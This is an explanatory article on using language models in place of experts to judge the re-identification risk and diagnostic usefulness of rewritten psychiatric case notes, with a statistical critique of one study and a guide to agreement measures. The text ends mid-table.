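# Using a language model in place of an expert to evaluate privacy and diagnosis

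## What it means to let a language model stand in for an expert

Large language models now do some of the checking that privacy specialists and physicians used to do. In a typical case, a hospital wants to share patient histories with outside researchers, so its staff first rewrite them, changing names, places and events. Before release, they need to know whether anyone could still recognise a patient, and whether a clinician could still reach the diagnosis from the new text. Both questions call for expertise, but experts are expensive, so the staff may ask a model instead. A language model whose judgement replaces an expert's is a *stand-in*. How far the hospital can trust it depends on exactly what the staff asked it to do.

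### What makes a text identifying

Take an invented case note:

> Anna Kowalska, 52, deputy head of the primary school in Port Ellery, attended the clinic on 14 March 2024, three weeks after the ferry she was on ran aground. She sleeps two hours a night, dreams of the water, feels detached from her family and will not cross a bridge. Her twin sister drove her to the appointment.

*De-identification* is any process that removes the link between such a text and the person it describes. *Re-identification* is working out whom a de-identified text is about. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of detail that make re-identification possible. A *direct identifier*, such as a name, points to one person by itself. A *quasi-identifier* fits many people and singles one out only in combination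 with others. For example, thousands of women are 52 and many are deputy heads, but perhaps only one 52-year-old deputy head was on that ferry.

US health-privacy law (HIPAA) gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). Under the "Safe Harbor" method, the hospital deletes 18 types of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. Kowalska's note would lose her name, the town and "14 March" but keep her age. Apart from a catch-all for unique characteristics, nothing on the list covers the ferry, the job or the twin. The hospital must therefore also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify her. HHS's examples of records that fail this condition include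 one that gives the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", one that mentions a multiple birth so unusual that the press reported it, and one that describes a series of operations from which a researcher could recognise a relative.

The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical or scientific knowledge analyses the data and concludes that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the text with other available information. Because the rule requires a person, a model's output can at most inform that analysis. Neither route brings the risk to zero, as HHS acknowledges. Garfinkel and colleagues similarly avoid the word "anonymization" because nobody can know whether another dataset exists that would restore the link, as a passenger list would for Kowalska. They add that finding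 quasi-identifiers in free text always takes knowledge of the domain, so a list of forbidden fields is not enough.

Every deletion also loses information. Without the ferry, a reader no longer knows what the nightmares are about. Changing the date of the accident from three weeks to three months before the visit makes the timeline harder to trace, but it also changes the diagnosis, because psychiatrists diagnose acute stress disorder only within the first month after a trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder after that. A hospital that checks only privacy can end up with texts that protect patients but lead researchers to wrong medical conclusions.

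### Why teams replace experts

The most obvious reason to use a language model in place of an expert is to save time. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford et al., 2025) compared a model with human evaluators at scoring machine-written clinical summaries. On average, the model took 22 seconds per summary and the humans took 600. At those rates, scoring a thousand summaries would take about 6 hours of computing or 167 hours of clinicians' time.

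Another reason to use a language model is that experts are scarce. In *Anonpsy*, a study of rewritten psychiatric histories, Lim and Kim (2026) therefore had psychiatrists assess 20 cases and GPT-5 assess all 90.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team thought that relying on experts alone would take too long and cost too much. When it asked experts to rate the chatbot, they had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it, and the work soon proved too tedious. The developers then took over the rating themselves, reasoning that they had absorbed how the experts thought, and used a model for the comparisons between systems. The experts were therefore first replaced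 by colleagues with less expertise, who worked alongside the model. Comparisons between models and "humans" often blur the difference between experts and these less expert raters.

Privacy testing has an added difficulty because the people best placed to recognise Anna Kowalska are her sister and her colleagues. Showing them her psychiatric history to see whether they recognise her would be the breach the hospital wants to prevent.

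### Three jobs called judging

Researchers use "LLM-as-a-judge" for several kinds of work, and the evidence that would justify trust differs among them.

Sometimes the model attempts a task whose answer the hospital already knows. It reads the rewritten note and tries to name the patient or, as a *diagnostic reasoner*, the disease. The staff can count its successes against the *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct, without asking an expert. They do need to establish that the model is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A correct name, unless it was a lucky guess, proves that the text can identify the patient. A failure shows only that one model, with one set of instructions and whatever information it had, did not succeed. The twin sister might still recognize the patient from a single sentence. In diagnosis, too, it is mostly the failures that are ambiguous,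 because a wrong answer may come from a damaged text or from a model that would have missed the disease in the original note too.

At other times a *grader* compares somebody else's answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. For example, if the reference answer is "acute stress disorder" and a diagnostic system has written "acute stress reaction", the grader must decide whether to give credit. Skill at diagnosis may help, but to check the grader, the hospital mainly needs a sample of such comparisons that clinicians have also made, including many near misses. It also needs a correct answer key, because even a flawless grader will produce wrong scores if the key is wrong. Stand-ins have achieved some of their best results on tightly defined tasks of this sort. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), a model sorted an AI system's replies to patients'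 questions about surgery into four categories that physicians had also used, and matched the physicians' reference standard 93.1% of the time.

The remaining job is to give an opinion on a scale. A *proxy insider*, a model told to act as someone who knows the patient, might rate from 1 to 5 how likely it is that the text gives her away. There is no answer key to check a rating of 3 against. Expert ratings are the usual substitute, but agreement with them shows only that the model shares the experts' opinion, including any tendency to overlook details such as ferries. Stronger evidence would come from testing whether people recognise patients more often in texts rated 4 than in texts rated 2. Somebody has to attempt the identification, which turns the opinion into a prediction about a task with a known answer.

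### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects these ideas with two kinds of error. Random error scatters the scores and makes them less reliable, while systematic error shifts them all in the same direction and makes them less valid. Asking a model ten times and averaging the answers reduces random error but not systematic error.

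Suppose a proxy insider has in effect learned that texts without names are safe. It gives Kowalska's note, with the name removed, a risk of 1, and it gives the same score the next day and after a change of font or word order. Its reliability is perfect, even though it fails every time to account for the ferry, a detail that could still identify someone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such an instrument to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and they propose a test for it. Make small edits to a text, and record two proportions:

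- *S*, the share of edits that should not affect the verdict after which the verdict stays the same;
- *R*, the share of edits that should change the verdict after which it does change.

The welded thermometer has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R can give these two faulty instruments the same score. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, so R cannot be inferred from a high S.

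They then measured how well seven models judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The verdict should change when an edit deletes "may" or widens the population the claim covers, but not when it only reformats the sentence. Three human annotators decided which edits altered the claim, so that no model set the standard for the others. Each model's cut-off was chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above, and the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56% of the edits that mattered. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict in only 21% of cases. Most of these models were small and cheap and the texts were not case notes, so a frontier model reading psychiatric histories may do much better. The test is easy to adapt to such histories. An evaluator could change "three weeks" to "three months" and check whether the diagnostic reasoner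 changes its diagnosis, or remove the ferry and check whether the risk rating falls.

Reliability still has to come first, because a model whose scores vary unpredictably cannot be valid. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out a procedure that compares the model with humans only after checking that its scores hold steady when the prompt's wording varies and that measurement error is acceptably low. In the chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the technical lead found that adding something to the prompt could change the scores even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

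### The measurement-theory critique

In their 2025 position paper, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges faster than they examined them. They take their standard from the social sciences, where researchers who measure something abstract, such as democracy or intelligence, have long had to argue that their scores mean what they claim. Following the computer scientists Jacobs and Wallach, they divide validity into seven kinds. The right-hand column below applies each kind to the hospital's rating of how recognisable a patient is.

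| Kind of validity | Requirement | A 1-to-5 recognisability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Scores look plausible | The ferry note scores above a routine note about flu |
| Content | The measure covers every relevant aspect | Jobs, relatives and events count as well as names |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same thing | Ratings rise and fall with those of privacy specialists |
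| Discriminant | Scores do not track something else | Long or dramatic texts do not score high for that reason alone |
| Predictive | Scores predict relevant outcomes | People recognise more patients in highly rated texts |
| Hypothesis | Scores fit what is already known | Restoring a deleted name raises the rating |
| Consequential | Use of the scores has acceptable effects | Relying on the rating does not expose patients |

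Early studies of model judges relied mainly on convergent evidence. They correlated the model's scores with human ratings and treated a good correlation as sufficient reason to use the model. Chehbouni and colleagues see four assumptions behind the use of model judges: that models can act as proxies for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

The critique of the proxy assumption starts with the human evaluations. A review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text found undefined criteria and instructions that lacked examples or clear scales. The critique then traces one widely used set of ratings, SummEval, in which people scored the fluency of news summaries from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers validated models against those scores but gave the models different tasks. One team used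 a scale from 1 to 3, another used a scale up to 100, another used head-to-head comparisons, and one did not define fluency. When the models and the people answer different questions, the correlation between their answers is hard to interpret. High uncertainty among the human raters can even make the correlation look better than it is.

Annotators can disagree even when the work is careful. The three annotators in the experiment by Chen and colleagues agreed well overall, but they differed on one batch of 46 sentences with an added explanatory phrase. One annotator judged that the claim had changed in 32 of them, while the other two almost never did. The instructions did not specify whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Two privacy specialists could disagree in the same way about Kowalska's twin sister, with one treating her as a detail and the other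 as a potential reader.

On capability, the critique cites experiments in which models applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, or confused one criterion with another. Models also give fluent reasons for their scores, but the studies that praised these explanations did not check whether the reasons had produced the scores. Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that a model's skill at a task affects how fit it is to judge that task. By that argument, a model that is poor at diagnosis is a doubtful grader of diagnoses. Others reply that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, which is surely true when the model has a reference answer to compare against.

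Using language models at scale risks having related models write, label and check the same texts. On cost, the critique's comparison is with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers also welcomed it as cheap and scalable before data quality declined and the workers' low pay drew criticism.

The paper's evidence comes from text summarisation, data labelling and safety filtering, and from a self-described non-exhaustive reading of commonly cited work. It does not show that stand-ins fail at diagnosis or privacy. Its relevance also varies across the three jobs. When a model tries to name the patient, flawed human ratings do no harm because nobody uses them to score the attempt, but it is still unclear whether the model is capable enough. When a model rates risk from 1 to 5, the experts' ratings are usually all there is to check it against, so the objection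 to the proxy assumption applies in full.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, turns the critique into 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. The questions cover whether the test set included hard cases, what the criteria miss, and what harm a wrong result could do. The paper also repeats that correlation with a reference covers only one aspect of validity. For the hospital, the harm from a wrong result depends on whether the model was judging diagnosis or privacy. A wrong diagnosis in a shared text misleads researchers, who may notice and correct it, but nobody can take back a patient's history once a neighbour has recognised the patient.

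## A worked case: GPT-5 as insider and diagnostician

Lim and Kim's study of rewritten psychiatric histories, published in July 2026 in a volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics, asked five psychiatrists and GPT-5 nearly the same questions, so their answers can be compared. GPT-5 acted both as a proxy insider, rating how recognisable the patients were, and as a diagnostic reasoner. According to Lim and Kim, the psychiatrists and GPT-5 agree that the histories rewritten by the pair's system, Anonpsy, support diagnosis as well as the originals do and are much harder to recognise. The claim about recognition has better support than the claim about diagnosis.

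### Two ways of rewriting a history

The histories come from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book from the American Psychiatric Association, which also publishes the DSM-5-TR, its manual of diagnoses. Each case comes with its diagnoses, which served as the reference standard. Lim and Kim used 90 of the 92 cases, leaving out two that involve more than one patient.

Anonpsy relies on a graph, a network of labelled points and links. All its steps use gpt-oss:120b, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model first converts the history into points for diagnoses, symptoms, treatments, past illnesses and the visit. Links record which symptom belongs to which diagnosis, what a treatment was for and what caused what. The graph dates every event in days from the visit. For each symptom, it stores up to four pieces of context: the situation, the patient's thought, the emotion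 and the behaviour.

The system then changes the details but keeps the links and the timing. It shifts the patient's age within limits that the diagnoses allow, may change the sex, and invents a new occupation and ethnicity. It replaces test results with other values in the same clinical range. The model rewrites the context of each symptom, working backwards from the most recent, and a filter rejects any version that is too close to the original wording. Finally, the model writes a new history from the altered graph.

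Anna Kowalska, the deputy head from the ferry, might become a 47-year-old male accountant whose coach left the road and who now refuses to enter tunnels. The accident would still have happened three weeks before the visit, so the diagnosis would still be acute stress disorder.

For comparison, Lim and Kim gave the same model a carefully engineered prompt and had it rewrite each history without a graph. If these rewrites had done as well, the graph would have been unnecessary.

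### What the psychiatrists and GPT-5 did

Lim and Kim recruited five board-certified psychiatrists through social media. For the diagnostic test, they drew 10 cases at random, and each psychiatrist read all three versions of each case in random order: the original, the graph method's version and the plain rewrite. The psychiatrists weren't told that the texts were versions of one another. They wrote down the most appropriate diagnosis, then said whether the book's diagnosis was consistent with the text.

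The privacy test used 10 other cases. The psychiatrists read the original first and then the two rewrites as an unlabelled pair. They chose the one that felt more similar to the original, explained their choice, and rated the re-identification risk of both on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, no risk | Only generic clinical features in common with the original |
| 2, minimal | Some common themes, but too little detail to identify the patient |
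| 3, moderate | Noticeable overlap in the story; a knowledgeable insider might suspect it is the same patient |
| 4, high | As for 3, plus at least one concrete anchor, such as an exact date, dose, place or rare event |
| 5, very high | A paraphrase of the same story with several anchors |

The scale measures how much of the original text survives, but whether a text is identifying also depends on other things. A close paraphrase of an unremarkable case of depression would score high even if it fitted thousands of people. A text that lost nine distinctive details but kept the ferry might score 4, although the ferry alone would be enough for Kowalska's colleagues to recognize the case.

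GPT-5 did both tests on all 90 cases. In the diagnostic test, it saw one version at a time and listed its diagnoses. It separately judged whether the book's diagnoses fitted the text. In the privacy test, Lim and Kim put the original history in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and told GPT-5 to act as someone who knows the patient. GPT-5 then received the two rewrites in random order, chose the one that more strongly evoked the patient, and rated both on the same scale. Its inside knowledge was the original text, which it could consult word for word while rating the rewrites.

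Lim and Kim scored the diagnoses with *soft-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two proportions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the reader's diagnoses that are in the answer key, and recall, *R*, is the share of the key that the reader found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the key lists post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder and the reader names only the first, then *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and F1 = 0.667. The score is "soft" because equivalent names count as matches. Before comparing GPT-5's answers with the key, Lim and Kim merged synonyms and removed specifiers, which describe the course or severity of a disorder. Differences in naming therefore don't lower the score, but the score also misses some clinical damage. "With psychotic features" is a specifier, so if a rewrite erased a depressed patient's delusions and GPT-5 answered "major depressive disorder", the score would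 not fall.

### The results side by side

| | Original | Graph method | Plain rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk, psychiatrists (10 cases) | – | 1.54 | 2.80 |
| Mean risk, GPT-5 (90 cases) | – | 1.66 | 1.99 |
| Chosen as more recognisable, psychiatrists | – | 18% | 82% |
| Chosen as more recognisable, GPT-5 | – | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Soft-F1, psychiatrists (10 cases) | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.743 |
| Soft-F1, GPT-5 (90 cases) | 0.644 | 0.567 | 0.662 |

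The psychiatrists' preference for the graph method on privacy is hard to dispute. In 41 of 50 comparisons, they found the plain rewrite more similar to the original, and they never rated a graph-method text above 3. Lim and Kim's significance test assumes that the 50 pairs of ratings are independent, but they are five opinions on each of 10 cases. This makes the reported p-value (p < 0.001) too low, though the difference is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis.

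The psychiatrists' comments explain the difference. One plain rewrite kept the order in which a depressed man's drugs had failed, their doses, his blood-pressure treatment and the sexual side effects that followed. A psychiatrist called it "more of a paraphrase". In a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder, by contrast, both methods left the patient recognisable. The plain rewrite kept anecdotes about the pandemic and cleaning with bleach. The graph method changed such details, but the compulsions dominated the story so much that they still brought the patient to mind.

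Only one of the graph method's texts received a 3 from two psychiatrists, and both pointed to a rare diagnosis, Lyme disease. Lim and Kim's error analysis describes how such a label can stay in a text. A patient was convinced that he had Lyme disease despite repeated negative tests. The model recorded this belief as a past illness, and the later steps kept it because they treated it as clinical structure. This was a medical failure as well as a privacy failure, because the text lost a mistaken belief that matters to a psychiatric diagnosis. The risk scale measures only the privacy failure.

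### The same ranking, a quarter of the gap

GPT-5 also rated the plain rewrites as riskier (p = 0.002), but the gap between the methods was 0.33 points in its ratings, compared with 1.26 in the psychiatrists'. Nearly all of this difference comes from the plain rewrites, which the psychiatrists rated 2.80 on average and GPT-5 rated 1.99. The two averages for the graph method were close.

That difference could change a hospital's decision. Lim and Kim count a score of 3 or more as at risk, and at least half of the psychiatrists' scores for the plain rewrites reached that level, but GPT-5's average corresponds to "minimal risk". With only GPT-5's ratings, a hospital would have known which method was safer but could easily have concluded that both were safe enough.

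Other researchers have also found a similar ranking but a different gap. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model with one human at rating the readability of code before and after a clean-up. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.77, but the model reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human did. The model exaggerated the gap relative to the human in that study but shrank it in the Anonpsy study, so no single rule for rescaling a model's scores would correct both.

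In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation, but it can change which texts a hospital releases if the hospital releases every text that scores below a fixed cutoff.

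Part of the difference between GPT-5 and the psychiatrists may come from which cases they rated rather than how they used the scale. The psychiatrists rated 10 cases and GPT-5 rated 90, and the plain rewrites may have worked unusually badly on those 10. GPT-5 rated those 10 too, so comparing the ratings on them alone would show how much this matters, but Lim and Kim do not report that comparison. They also report no measure of case-by-case agreement, such as a correlation, chance-corrected agreement, or a count of the texts that both GPT-5 and the psychiatrists scored 3 or higher.

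Average scores can't show whether a model agrees with psychiatrists about individual patients. Suppose psychiatrists score two patients' texts 4 and 1, and a model scores them 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but a hospital relying on the model would release the text that the psychiatrists consider dangerous and hold back the harmless one. The Anonpsy results show that GPT-5 can tell, on average, which of two rewriting methods leaves more of the original in place. They don't show whether it can identify the patients at risk, which a hospital needs to know before releasing individual records.

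Even the agreement about the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only two ways to rank two methods, and a much simpler instrument also found the right one. Lim and Kim used a small language model to represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then computed the cosine similarity between the original and each rewrite, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The plain rewrites averaged 0.790 and the graph method's texts 0.718. This calculation involves no insider, scale or judgement about privacy, so GPT-5's ranking may reflect little more than general resemblance between texts. The graph method also had an advantage on any measure of resemblance, because its filter had rejected rewrites that were too similar.

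Showing the texts side by side may also have affected the scores. When the psychiatrists picked the plain rewrite as more similar, they gave it 3.12 on average; in the other nine comparisons they gave it 1.33. Some of that difference must reflect the texts, but people may also rate two texts further apart after choosing one as more similar. A hospital deciding whether to release one rewritten note has no second version to compare it with.

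Outside researchers will soon struggle to repeat GPT-5's ratings because OpenAI will shut the model off in its standard programming interface on 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends a GPT-6.1 model in its place. A newer model may well be a better judge, but its scores may not be comparable with GPT-5's. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, the two models differed in how severely they scored, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

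### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Lim and Kim wanted to show that rewriting does not harm diagnosis. They found no statistically significant differences between the psychiatrists' scores for the three versions and concluded that the graph method "does not reduce diagnostic usability". That conclusion does not follow. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small study noise can hide a real difference. The smaller the study, the more likely it is to miss harm caused by rewriting. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

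Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* how to support a claim of equivalence. The researcher first decides what size of difference would be too small to matter, such as anything between −0.05 and +0.05. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference below the lower limit, and both must succeed. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

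Lim and Kim's figures are sufficient for a rough version of the check. For the psychiatrists' soft-F1, the estimated difference between the originals and the graph method is 0.005, with a standard error of 0.062. The 90% interval is

0.005 ± 1.645 × 0.062, or from −0.097 to 0.107.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 0.107 to a gain of 0.097 from rewriting. For the plain rewrites compared with the graph method, the interval runs from −0.078 to 0.126. A limit of 0.05 would be reasonable, because Lim and Kim treat a fall of that size as a real loss elsewhere in the paper. Neither interval stays within 0.05 of zero. If the estimate stayed at 0.005, the psychiatrists would need to give about five times as many ratings to show equivalence with the originals.

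The yes-or-no answers lean further against the graph method. The psychiatrists found the book's diagnosis consistent with 96% of the originals, 96% of the plain rewrites and 90% of the graph method's texts. Each version received 50 answers, so the rejections numbered two, two and five. Lim and Kim's statistical model estimates that the odds of a "yes" were three times as high for the originals as for the graph method. They report no difference because the 95% interval around that estimate includes zero effect, though only barely. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, their model implies a probability of about 95% that the graph method did worse. Three extra rejections are too few to show that the method does harm, but they don't rule it out.

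The design could also have hidden a loss, because each psychiatrist read three versions of every case and may have recognised the repeated clinical picture, particularly in the plain rewrites, which closely resembled the originals. A psychiatrist who had worked out the diagnosis from one version could then have carried it over to the next, making the three scores more similar. Giving each psychiatrist only one version of a case would prevent this but require more psychiatrists.

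### A table that contradicts itself

GPT-5 diagnosed nine times as many cases, so its results should be more informative. Its average soft-F1 was 0.077 lower for the graph method than for the originals and 0.095 lower than for the plain rewrites. Lim and Kim tested these differences in two stages. An overall test, Friedman's, asks whether the three versions differ at all, and it gave p < 0.001. Pairwise Wilcoxon tests then ask which versions differ from which:

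| Comparison | Difference in mean soft-F1 | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| Graph method and plain rewrite | 0.095 | 0.997 |
| Graph method and original | 0.077 | 1.000 |
| Plain rewrite and original | 0.018 | 0.602 |

Lim and Kim conclude from the pairwise results that the graph method preserves diagnostic usability. But it would be very odd for three versions to differ so clearly overall while no two of them showed any sign of differing. The overall and pairwise tests use the data differently and can disagree in borderline cases, but this is not a borderline case. The smallest of the three differences also has the lowest p-value, which is strange.

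The contradiction is clearer in the paper's ablation study, in which Lim and Kim removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. GPT-5's soft-F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.525 when the model rewrote the symptoms from earliest to latest instead of backwards. Lim and Kim report p = 0.048 and conclude that the backward order protects the diagnosis. They therefore count a fall of 0.050 as damage when it supports a design choice, but treat the larger fall of 0.077 from the originals as no change.

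One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that the pairwise tests were one-sided. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction, chosen beforehand. If the data go the other way, the p-value approaches 1 however large the difference is. In that case, according to *Failing the Future*, a report of three failed attempts to replicate a psychology experiment, the one-sided p-value is one minus half the two-sided one. Suppose that Lim and Kim's software tested whether the graph method scored *higher* than the alternatives. Then 0.997 corresponds to a two-sided p of 0.006, and 1.000 to 0.001 or less. The 0.602 for the plain rewrites and the originals corresponds to about 0.80. On this reading, the graph method did significantly worse than both alternatives, which did not differ significantly from each other. The averages show the same pattern, which would also explain the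 result of the overall test.

A rough calculation also makes the p-value of 0.006 believable. If GPT-5's scores for two versions of the same case correlate at 0.5, a difference of 0.095 over 90 cases is about 2.8 standard errors, giving a two-sided p of roughly 0.006. Lim and Kim did use a one-sided test for cosine similarity.

One weakness of the conjecture is that the paper labels the pairwise values as Holm-corrected, meaning adjusted for the number of comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, so an uncorrected 0.602 would have appeared as 1. The conjecture therefore requires that the paper also printed uncorrected values by mistake. Rerunning the two-sided tests on the 90 sets of scores would settle the question in minutes.

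If the conjecture is right, GPT-5 detected a loss of diagnostic information where the paper reports none. Even then, the rewriting might not explain the whole loss, because GPT-5 may have memorised the published cases and recognised them more easily in the versions closest to the book.

Some other figures in the paper do not fit together either:

- The originals score 0.644 in the main GPT-5 analysis and 0.665 in a supporting one that, according to Lim and Kim, used the same procedure. The graph method scores 0.567 in both, but 0.575 in the ablation study.
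- In the ablation study, GPT-5 found the book's diagnoses acceptable for a proportion of 0.765 of the graph method's texts. No whole number of cases out of 90 gives that proportion, since 68 would give 0.756 and 69 would give 0.767.
- Reversing the order of rewriting raised GPT-5's average risk score from 1.656 to 2.070, with p = 0.748. The smaller gap of 0.333 between the graph method and the plain rewrites had p = 0.002. Whole-number ratings of 90 texts cannot average 2.070 either.

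The second and third discrepancies suggest that some of the ablation figures are based on fewer than 90 cases, perhaps because GPT-5 returned no usable answer for the rest. The paper doesn't show that the missing cases were typical, so leaving them out may have biased the figures. Missing cases would not explain the p-value of 0.748, however. Lim and Kim conclude from it that the order of rewriting has little effect on privacy, although the averages suggest that order has a larger effect than the one they report between the two methods.

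These problems do not affect the psychiatrists' privacy ratings, which are internally consistent. The averages for chosen and unchosen texts combine exactly into the overall averages of 2.80 and 1.54. If these are errors, they are in the analysis of GPT-5's answers, not in the answers. A team that uses a language model in place of an expert because it can rate every case still needs someone to check what the ratings mean.

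### Neither the psychiatrists nor GPT-5 knew the patients

The study judges GPT-5 against psychiatrists who were not insiders themselves. They had never met the patients and had read the original history only moments before. They were matching two texts, whereas a real insider would match a text with a person they know. Kowalska's sister has never seen the clinic's note and may not know the dose of any drug in it, so she could miss a resemblance that is obvious to a psychiatrist who has just read the original. But she also knows a great deal that the note leaves out. The psychiatrists' ratings could therefore overstate or understate what real insiders would recognise. GPT-5 shares this limitation, and closer agreement with the psychiatrists would not remove it.

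Researchers can test real insiders without causing a breach if they choose people who already have access to the records. *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* (Meystre, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested 19 physicians from the acute medicine wards of a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City. Software replaced the identifiers in the discharge summaries of 86 recent patients with realistic substitutes and left the clinical narrative unchanged. At least two physicians read each summary and said whether they recognised the patient. The researchers checked any name they proposed.

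Three physicians thought they recognised four patients in total, from a procedure, a diagnosis, a treatment or a scan. They gave the wrong name or could not remember one, so nobody correctly identified a patient. With 86 patients, that result is compatible with a true identification rate of up to about 3.4%. Several of the junior doctors had spent only two weeks on the wards in the previous six months and may never have met the patients they read about. Discharge summaries from a medical ward also tend to include much less about a person's life than psychiatric histories do.

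On Lim and Kim's scale, a text scores 3 when an insider "might" suspect that it describes the same patient. The physicians in Salt Lake City had that suspicion about four patients, and the researchers could not confirm it for any of them.

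## Measuring agreement with experts

Lim and Kim's averages cannot show whether GPT-5 and the psychiatrists rated the same patients as worrying. To find out, a hospital has to have experts and the model rate the same texts, then compare the ratings text by text. The arithmetic is simple, but poor choices of texts, experts or statistics can make a bad substitute for experts look good.

### Setting up the comparison

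1. Choose the texts. Most case notes in a random sample are easy, so the hospital should add some with rare diagnoses, unusual events and details that only look harmless, like Anna Kowalska's ferry. It should leave out any text that helped someone write the model's prompt.
2. Recruit enough experts. With only two, nobody can tell which of them is out of line. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, recommend adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than about 0.05.
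3. Have the experts rate alone, without seeing the model's ratings or one another's, and without knowing which system wrote a text.
4. Give the model the same information and the same rubric. If the model can consult the original history, as GPT-5 could, while the experts rely on memory, a disagreement may come from the difference in information.
5. Fix the acceptance rule before anyone sees the ratings. The rule names the statistic, the smallest acceptable result and what happens if the model fails. Without it, a team can compute several statistics and report the most flattering.

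Few healthcare studies that use a model as a judge involve many human experts. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 such studies. Thirteen involved no human expert, 21 involved between one and four, and only five involved 20 or more. Six did not state their experts' credentials. In those that did, the experts ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience.

The experts' task also varied. Some wrote reference answers, some rated the same outputs as the model, and some only reviewed a sample of the model's ratings. Li and colleagues consider reference answers the strongest check because they exist independently of the model.

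### Six statistics for the same ratings

Suppose an expert rates the re-identification risk of four texts as 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model has the order exactly right and every score wrong. Depending on the statistic, its agreement with the expert is anywhere from worse than chance to perfect:

| Statistic | Suits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A first look at any set of categories | 0% |
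| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories such as diagnoses | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, an ordered scale | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with or without gaps in the data | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation | Deciding which texts to review first | 1.00 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of texts with identical ratings. *Cohen's kappa* corrects it for luck:

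κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of identical ratings, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if both raters kept their overall rates of each answer but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain kappa treats ratings of 1 and 5 as no worse a disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more, in this case by squaring them.

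*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, and the table again uses squared differences. Alpha suits most expert panels because it still works when each expert has rated only some of the texts.

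The *intraclass correlation* is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between texts. The rest comes from noise and from some raters being generally harsher than others. One version ignores differences in harshness and would give this model 1.00, so a paper needs to state which version it used.

*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the texts, not their scores. That is enough if the hospital wants to know which texts to check first. But if the hospital releases every text that scores below 3, it would hold back three of these texts using the expert's scores and only two using the model's. In that case, it should also convert both sets of scores into "release" or "hold" decisions and measure how well those agree.

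### The prevalence problem

Suppose an expert and a model each label 100 texts as identifying or not identifying. The table shows two possible results, one from an ordinary sample in which few texts are identifying and one from a sample in which about half are.

| | Both: identifying | Expert only | Model only | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 1 | 2 | 1 | 96 | 97% | 0.39 |
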